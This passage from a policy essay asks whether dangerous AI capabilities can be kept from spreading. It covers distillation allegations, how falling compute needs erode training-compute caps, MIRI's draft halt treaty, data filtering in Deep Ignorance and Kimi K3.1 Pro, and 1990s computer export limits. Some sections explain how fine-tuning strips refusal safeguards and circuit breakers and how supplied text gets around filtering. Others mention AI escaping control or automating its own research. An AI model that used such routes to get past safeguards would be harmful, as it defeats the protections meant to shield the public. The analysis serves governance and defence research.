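The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, calling the US allegations groundless, defending distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatening countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

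Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic sells the product that the accused companies allegedly copied, and it campaigns for export controls, which it says the allegations support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry.

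The number of exchanges suggests that distillation helped with only part of the training. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the 45 million exchanges alleged in February and June would contain about 90 billion tokens. A large language model's initial training usually uses more than ten trillion. The exchanges could not replace that training, but they could be very useful later, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

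The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April White House memorandum that concedes the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. A weaker copy can still be above the hazard level, and Anthropic expects copies to lack the original's safeguards. A company can protect a model by keeping it private, but distillers target even the most capable models once customers have access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

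### More developers reach each level while the leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys more performance, which helps the largest spenders too. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which applied it to training data.

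The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* show how the two effects combine. Chips improve 1.5-fold a year, and the report conservatively estimates that algorithms improve threefold. With a constant budget, a developer's effective compute therefore grows 4.5-fold a year. The leaders also increase their spending about 2.5-fold a year, so their effective compute grows a little over 11-fold.

Suppose the small developer starts with a hundredth of the leader's budget. It matches the leader's original capability after about 3.1 years, since 4.5 to the power of 3.1 is roughly 100. It has then crossed any fixed threshold that the leader had reached at the start. Over the same period, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 100 times to about 1,650 times.

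Prices for using models have moved in the same two directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on difficult benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year, while the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year because they were larger and did more computation per answer.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

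The access effect can be put into a simple formula. Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability takes *K*₀ operations to train, and the number needed halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer needs

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

A developer limited to *B* operations has enough compute once *K*(*t*) has fallen to *B*, which takes *h* × log₂(*K*₀/*B*) months. If *K*₀ is 10²⁶ and *B* is 10²⁴, the requirement must fall a hundredfold, or 6.6 halvings. The developer waits about 53 months if the halving time is eight months, and about 27 months if it is four.

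The wait is shorter for a developer with a fixed budget in dollars, because chips also get cheaper. If the price per operation halves every 24 months and the number of operations needed halves every eight, the total cost halves every six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). After 40 months, a hundredth of the original budget is enough.

To keep this capability out of reach with a compute cap, a regulator must lower the cap at the same rate as *K*(*t*). With an eight-month halving time, a cap that starts at 10²⁶ has to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four. If the regulator reviews the cap once a year, each review must set it at the level that will be needed by the next review, which is 2.8 times lower than the level needed on the day it is set.

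A frontier-tracking rule loses coverage of today's capabilities for two reasons. Take Kumar and Manning's rule, which covers models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and let the largest run grow by a factor *g* each year. The compute needed for today's frontier capability falls to *K*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*), while the rule's threshold rises to (*K*₀/10) × *g*^(*t*/12). They meet after

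*t* = log₂(10) / (1/*h* + log₂(*g*)/12) months.

If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after about 11 months a developer can train a new model as capable as today's best without being covered by a frontier-tracking threshold. If efficiency did not improve, this would take about 18 months.

### How fast efficiency improves

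The best-known estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only the initial stage of training, and much of the recent progress in reasoning has happened in later stages.

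Newer estimates show compute requirements falling faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of general ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement shows it falling about 60-fold.

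A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the same post objects that this result comes from a few wasteful models. In the commenter's view, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less by avoiding the waste. This is a good objection to 60-fold as a measure of how fast the best methods improve. But a regulator who sets *K*₀ at the compute the first developer happened to use has the same problem, because the compute required may drop sharply as soon as a more efficient company tries.

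Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers often don't disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and companies can tune models to do well on them.

The table applies the formulas to these estimates, on the assumption that the largest run grows about fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

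| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time until 1% of the original compute is enough | Cap needed after two years to block a 10²⁶ capability | Time until the one-tenth rule loses today's frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 80 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 56 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 11 months |
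| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 24 months | 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 20 months | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 13 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 5 months |

The uncertainty undermines the fixed line much more than the moving one. From the top row to the bottom, the wait for a developer with 1% of the compute shrinks by a factor of six. The right cap after two years shrinks by a factor of 900, so a regulator who followed a respectable estimate could still get the cap badly wrong. The moving rule's coverage shrinks only from 12 months to five, because growth in the largest run would end it within about 17 months anyway.

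Because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has stayed the same since 2023, developers can now match the capability it originally marked while staying below it. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, about 5 × 10²³ operations now achieve what took 10²⁵ three years ago. At Epoch AI's best guess, 10²² would be enough. Barnett considers the extreme case in which one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks limits on compute would probably stop working altogether at that point. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which is why some proposals for a fixed line also restrict research.

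### Small developers may gain less

All these figures assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that they don't. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed to measure how much each had contributed. The improvements they tested together made training less than 10 times more efficient, and improvements described by other researchers multiplied that by less than 10 again. Small training runs therefore became less than 100 times more efficient, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

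Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. For the same performance, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending these trends to the size of notable training runs in 2023, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

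Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in their historical data and found it negligible. The later experiments are better suited to detecting it because they change one thing at a time, but they are tiny, stopping at around 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI notes that the figures for 2023 therefore extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence against a single efficiency figure conclusive, which seems too strong given such a long extrapolation. The experiments also don't measure gains from data or later training, and gpt-oss-20b shows that these gains can be large at a modest 2020 budget.

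If the effect is real, dangerous capabilities will take longer to reach individuals than the formula predicts. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $1 billion. For somebody with $1,000 to repeat it, the cost must fall a millionfold, or about 20 halvings. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, that takes about ten years at the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. It takes about 18 if algorithms improve only a hundredfold every 11 years, the upper limit for small runs. Distillation could shorten either period considerably.

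Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times more efficient at turning compute into benchmark scores than those at the 10th. A compute cap low enough to be safe for an average developer could therefore be far too high for a very efficient one.

### Do small developers catch up with the leaders?

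*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the leaders' advantage. It measures performance by loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts text. In its main equation, loss is 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, where *C* is effective compute. Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the error above the floor of 1.7. The paper compares a "meek" developer, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with a leader that starts with the same budget and increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

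The leader's advantage in loss peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks slowly as both models approach the floor. In the same equation, the advantage doesn't fall to half its peak until about nine years after the start. The paper calls the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few companies. Its evidence that the gap shrinks was mixed. The gap had narrowed between the best models and those with a fixed price per answer, but it looked constant or growing for models of a fixed size.

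In July 2026 Fogelson and colleagues, a group that included all three authors, qualified the argument by showing that convergence depends on how one measures performance. Let *P*(*C*) be the performance achieved with compute *C*, and let two developers' effective compute grow each year by factors of *b* and *a*, with *b* larger than *a*. Performance converges if *P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) shrinks to zero over time. This always happens on a measure with a maximum, because both developers approach it.

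On a measure with no maximum, developers converge only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, apart from some unusual cases. The logarithm of compute grows steadily, at rate log *b* for the leader and log *a* for the other developer, so the leader's advantage keeps growing if performance follows log *C*. If performance follows log log *C* instead, the gap stays constant at log(log *b* / log *a*).

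The same skill can be measured with or without an upper limit. The share of four-hour tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, so small developers eventually catch up. The length of task that a model can complete half the time has no such limit, so the leaders can keep pulling further ahead. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion but can still lose to a stronger chess program.

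Results from 2026 fit this revised version better than the original. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on science questions, where both scored above 90%, but was far behind at rewriting programs. These results support the idea that gaps close near a test's maximum score. They don't show that a developer with a constant budget can keep up, because the companies behind the best open models have large budgets and may have trained them on answers from rivals' models. Open models have steadily lagged closed ones by several months, as one would expect if both groups' effective compute were growing at similar rates.

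Tight budgets still limit what developers can build. DeepSeek's V4 handles only text, which a Chinese technology blogger cited by Lawfare attributes to shortages of computing power and money. Leading developers can also slow the others by keeping better methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy would delay convergence, though not prevent it as long as some progress still reaches everyone.

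Some harms require only that a model reach a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach such capabilities eventually if methods and chips keep improving for everyone, so limits on compute can only delay them. Other dangers have no clear maximum, including how many targets attackers can hit and how quickly they can adapt to active defenders. A larger budget may remain an advantage for these.

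## What would it take to hold a fixed line?

There are two ways to make a fixed line last longer than a limit on compute alone could. Governments could stop everyone from training models past the line, which in the long run also means stopping the research that makes training cheaper. Or developers could keep publishing weights but leave the dangerous ability out of them.

### Stopping all training past the line

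*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at the first option. It presents a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest version so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. They worry mainly about a system escaping human control, but they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well.

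| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; inspectors monitor it and check that it uses only approved methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place | Legal only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification | Illegal |
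| Running existing models, or building narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Legal |

The upper limit is low enough that it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. But the limit allows more capable models every year that research continues. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as they assume, developers could have trained a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit by spring 2026, about 15 months after R1's release.

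To enforce a compute cap, inspectors must know where the chips are. The coalition would track them through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and consolidate them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only newly made chips. These will soon greatly outnumber the old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

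At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could do some of this checking and allow fewer inspections.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The chip limit therefore does little to enforce the lower threshold, and it protects the upper one mainly by making an illegal run very slow. It doesn't cover somebody with eight chips in a basement, the case Toner thought hopeless.

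### Why the agreement restricts research

The draft limits research in response to falling compute needs. If a given capability takes a third as much compute each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by a factor of three each year too. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 can do now. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of those and think it would be wrong to try.

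They have two further reasons. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, which would give the coalition little warning. The transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, a reduction that would take nearly two years at the usual rate of progress. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, and a compute cap would not restrict it.

The coalition would ban the research by law and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check that it had stopped. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, since these would be evidence of illegal research.

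This part of the agreement would have to work extremely well. Even if the ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, after five years one chip could do what takes 16 today. Threefold is also a low estimate. Without a ban, that change would take 14 months at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

It may also be getting harder to police. Given how many research bugs Astra can fix, a small group with good models could probably do research that once needed a larger group. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, it could find algorithms efficient enough to offset the limits on hardware.

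### Violations and costs

The inspections are meant to catch secret violations and would do nothing about a country that openly ignored the agreement or never joined it. Against such a country, the coalition would use controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by whatever other means they had. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

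The agreement lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke it might build a dangerous system before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries far more time to respond, perhaps a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI and to make the agreement easier to accept.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would give up the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The leading companies would have to stop building more capable models for as long as the halt lasted, because their recent models are far above the limit. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues argue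 that the present course is worse in this last respect, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

These burdens may be justified if the alternative is a serious chance of human extinction, and Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance would be enough. They are much harder to justify if the only aim is to keep terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, because a government would be stopping nearly all progress in general AI to control a small part of what it can do.

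### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon.

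AI chips have some of the properties that make this system workable. Frontier training needs thousands of them, few companies can make them, and large clusters use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh plutonium. Chip inspections would also serve a similar purpose to the IAEA's, which can't physically stop a country from building a bomb but can warn other countries early enough for them to act.

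The comparison fails because better methods reduce the amount of compute an AI capability needs, while the amount of material a bomb needs has a physical minimum. Critics have long argued that the IAEA's figures are too high because a skilled designer needs less material, but physics limits how much less. Better centrifuges have made uranium cheaper to enrich without changing how much of it a bomb needs. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten years. If plutonium behaved the same way, 8 kilograms would shrink to about 0.14 grams. The IAEA can leave physicists free to publish most of their work because knowledge alone doesn't replace the material. MIRI's inspectors could not give AI researchers the same freedom, because published methods could reduce the compute needed.

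An even bigger difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that models can be copied. Nuclear safeguards have survived several failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. These failures were serious, but North Korea's bomb did not give every other country a bomb, whereas one country that publishes a dangerous model gives it to everyone. Warning within a month might be enough to interrupt a training run that takes several months, but it would come far too late to contain a file that people can copy within hours.

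### Keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The second option needs no inspectors, at least for a developer who wants to cooperate. Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or disrupt its processing of dangerous topics. The knowledge usually survives, so users can often recover it with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried removing dangerous text from the training data before training began, so that there would be nothing to recover. The researchers were mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

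The researchers trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. The first passed any document with fewer than two technical terms common in writing about biological threats, which cleared about 91% of the documents using very little compute. In the second, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts classified the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the total compute. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first, or 8% to 9% of the total.

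The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. It is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran 1,076 questions in a format that never showed the model all the options together. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

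The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they still did much worse on the subject than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much training. One of them, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models' performance on biological threats.

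That is impressive for a safeguard on open weights, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. The retraining took 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could do much more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder to get than computing time. The documents and questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. Getting the data would be a real obstacle for a small group, but a much smaller one for a government with its own weapons scientists.

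Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions when they could read a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find such a passage can also read it without a model. That is only partly reassuring, because much of a model's value to a novice is in explaining a difficult text and applying it to their problem.

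It is also unclear whether the results apply to frontier models. The test models were small, handled only text and could not act as agents. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. A model that strong might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it still knows. The tests also measured factual knowledge, but novices mostly lack laboratory skill. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering one useful layer of defence and don't suggest it could hold a line by itself.

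### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger scale, to limit a model's hacking ability. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the model in October 2026, describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. The model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of the announcement, that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

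It then compared the two versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for both versions and two other open models.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
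|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. These scores can't show whether the model has passed Mythos Preview, because they come from Moonshot's own test and not ExploitBench. Outside tests confirm that the filtered model is much better at hacking than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 64% on a cybersecurity index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 41%.

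*Deep Ignorance* suggests one reason biology may be easier to filter. Filtering had worked for scientific facts, but in other researchers' experiments it had not reliably made models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like that. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have an excellent coding assistant.

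Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it will break, test the guess and learn from the error message. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, so a company that removed this skill could not sell a coding model. A model can also rediscover hacking techniques by trial and error on a computer, while trial and error in biology would require a laboratory.

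Moonshot's result may still understate how much filtering could reduce a model's hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training, while Moonshot started with K3 after its initial training and filtered only the data that came later. Removing security material from the start might lower the model's score by more than 9.5 points. Testing this would be much more expensive, because the company would have to train a frontier model from scratch.

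Moonshot used filtering to stay behind a moving frontier, not to hold a fixed line. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones once closed models had improved further.

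### One developer that doesn't take part

A fixed line on open weights holds only if every capable developer respects it. Suppose 20 developers could publish a model above the line, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If an agreement cut each developer's chance to 1%, the yearly risk would fall to 18%, but the risk over five years would still be 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a policy that persuades most developers can still fail quickly.

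In Moonshot's own table, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's filtering therefore kept the best open score on this test from rising from 85.7% to 90.5%, a difference about half as large as the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score. If the hazard level were 80%, both companies would have crossed it. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect their own old software. This may be true, but it is an argument for letting the ability spread gradually, which means abandoning the fixed line.

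Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must be global mainly because a single country could defect. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two governments to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country and to keep chips away from those that refuse.

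This reply is fairly strong against a company, because its own government could shut it down, and a company that moved to a country outside the agreement would struggle to get thousands of chips there. It is weaker against a country that makes its own chips, and it weakens further each year if some research continues despite the ban.

China would be the most important member for open weights, since most of the capable open models are Chinese. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. The effect on open weights would depend largely on whether the final rules counted a general coding model such as K3.1 Pro as one of these tools. But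 the proposal shows that China's government has its own reasons to limit what its companies publish, even without a treaty.

An agreement on the scale that MIRI proposes still looks far off. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding the restrictions in stages.

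### Weights that are already public

The UK AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The licence for its predecessor, K3, lets users modify and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed.

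MIRI's draft agreement would leave such models in use, because it restricts training and lets people keep running existing ones. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. That exceeds the limit of 16 chips, so anyone who wanted to run it at full speed would need a monitored facility. The much smaller GLM-5.3 would fit on five H100s, which cost about $160,000 at 2025 prices and would need no monitoring. Smaller models of similar skill will probably follow unless the halt stops people from developing them.

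Filtering has to happen during training, so it can't repair a published model. Attackers could keep using old unfiltered copies even after everyone else had switched to newer models. Filtering future models would therefore prevent only the harm that attackers can't already do with today's open models.

That category is shrinking in hacking but may still be large in biology. No one has publicly shown that an open model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, although an open model may already have matched the closed model that first worried Anthropic. Developers who began filtering biology now could keep later models from adding much to what existing ones can do. They would have to start before an unfiltered model is good enough to make the effort pointless.

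### A line crossed before the agreement starts

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would take much more invasive measures. They wrote this in November 2025, six months after Anthropic took its first precaution over chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now acts as though its models could significantly help people make such weapons, and OpenAI has declared that Astra meets its Critical level for hacking.

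For those two dangers, the draft would already be too late to work as designed. Governments would also have to protect the existing closed weights from theft, perhaps by law, and require strict safeguards on their use. Inspectors would need to know which models people were running on the monitored chips, and possibly for what purpose. None of these measures would cover a model running on a few unmonitored chips.

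The coalition could instead choose a higher line that nobody has crossed yet, such as AI that can fully automate AI research. MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, so the draft could still serve its main purpose. But if the coalition raises the line every time somebody crosses it, the line is no longer fixed, even if each increase is meant to be the last. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to act quickly. The longer governments wait, the more chips there are to find, and the more likely it is that some country has built a secret facility.

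Filtering can start later, even after closed models have crossed the line, as long as open models have not. The crossing lag gives open developers some months to respond to the first warning. For biology, that would mean filtering as soon as a leading company declares a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Waiting for proof that novices can succeed would probably use up the whole lag. Developers who train on closed models' answers would also have to filter those answers, which could bring back knowledge the developers had removed from their own data.

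## Can the most capable AI be kept in a few hands?

A frontier-tracking policy lets older capabilities spread and tries to keep only the best systems scarce. The closest precedent is American export controls on computers, which began in the 1940s and aimed to keep rivals from using Western machines to design weapons or break codes. By the 1990s, computers were improving so fast that officials had to reconsider every few years which ones were still worth restricting.

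### A limit with a floor and a ceiling

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, argued that computer export controls make sense only under three conditions. Some important military problems must require a very powerful computer. At least one country that worries the United States must have the skill to use one. The computers must also have features that let governments control who gets them.

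The study used these conditions to find a lower and an upper bound for the export limit, both measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The lower bound was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, usually because it was small, cheap to expand and sold in large numbers through many dealers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new product passed beyond control about two years after its launch. A limit below the lower bound would burden exporters without keeping the machines from anyone.

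Military uses set the upper bound. The researchers asked people who worked on each use, such as designing fighter aircraft or detecting submarines, for the least powerful computer that could do the job. Some uses still needed computers whose spread could be controlled, and the limit had to stay below the lowest computing power that any of them required. A higher limit would have released the machines needed for that use.

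In mid-1995 the lower bound was between 4,000 and 5,000 Mtops. The least demanding uses in one group of military applications required about 7,000, and those in another required about 10,000, so a limit of 6,000 would have passed the test. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the least demanding uses in both groups. The requirements also tended to fall as algorithms improved, as they do for AI capabilities.

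Once ordinary computers are good enough for a military use, export controls can no longer protect that use. The study describes such uses as "given up". In 1995 these included a large share of the roughly 600 research and design tasks it examined, many of which needed less than 1,000 Mtops. They also included the basic computing tasks in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the original reasons for the controls.

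The same test applies to AI models. The lower bound is the best open-weight model, because anyone can have it, and the upper bound is the hazard level. A limit can keep hazardous capabilities restricted only while open models are below the hazard level. GLM-5.3 has probably reached that level for building software exploits.

### How the computer limits rose

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the American limits on computer exports. The table shows the performance above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996, the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

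| Announced | Export limit (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 Mtops from 1996, but the government dropped the distinction in 2000. Some increase was unavoidable because most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops by 2004, and the 1996 limit would have covered many ordinary office machines.

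The government nevertheless raised the limit faster than it had to. The White House justified the increase to 190,000 Mtops by predicting that ten companies would soon sell computers that powerful. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that only one of them was making such a machine. An earlier GAO review, also titled *Export Controls*, had found no sign in 1998 that countries like China could freely buy machines above even 2,000 Mtops from foreign sellers.

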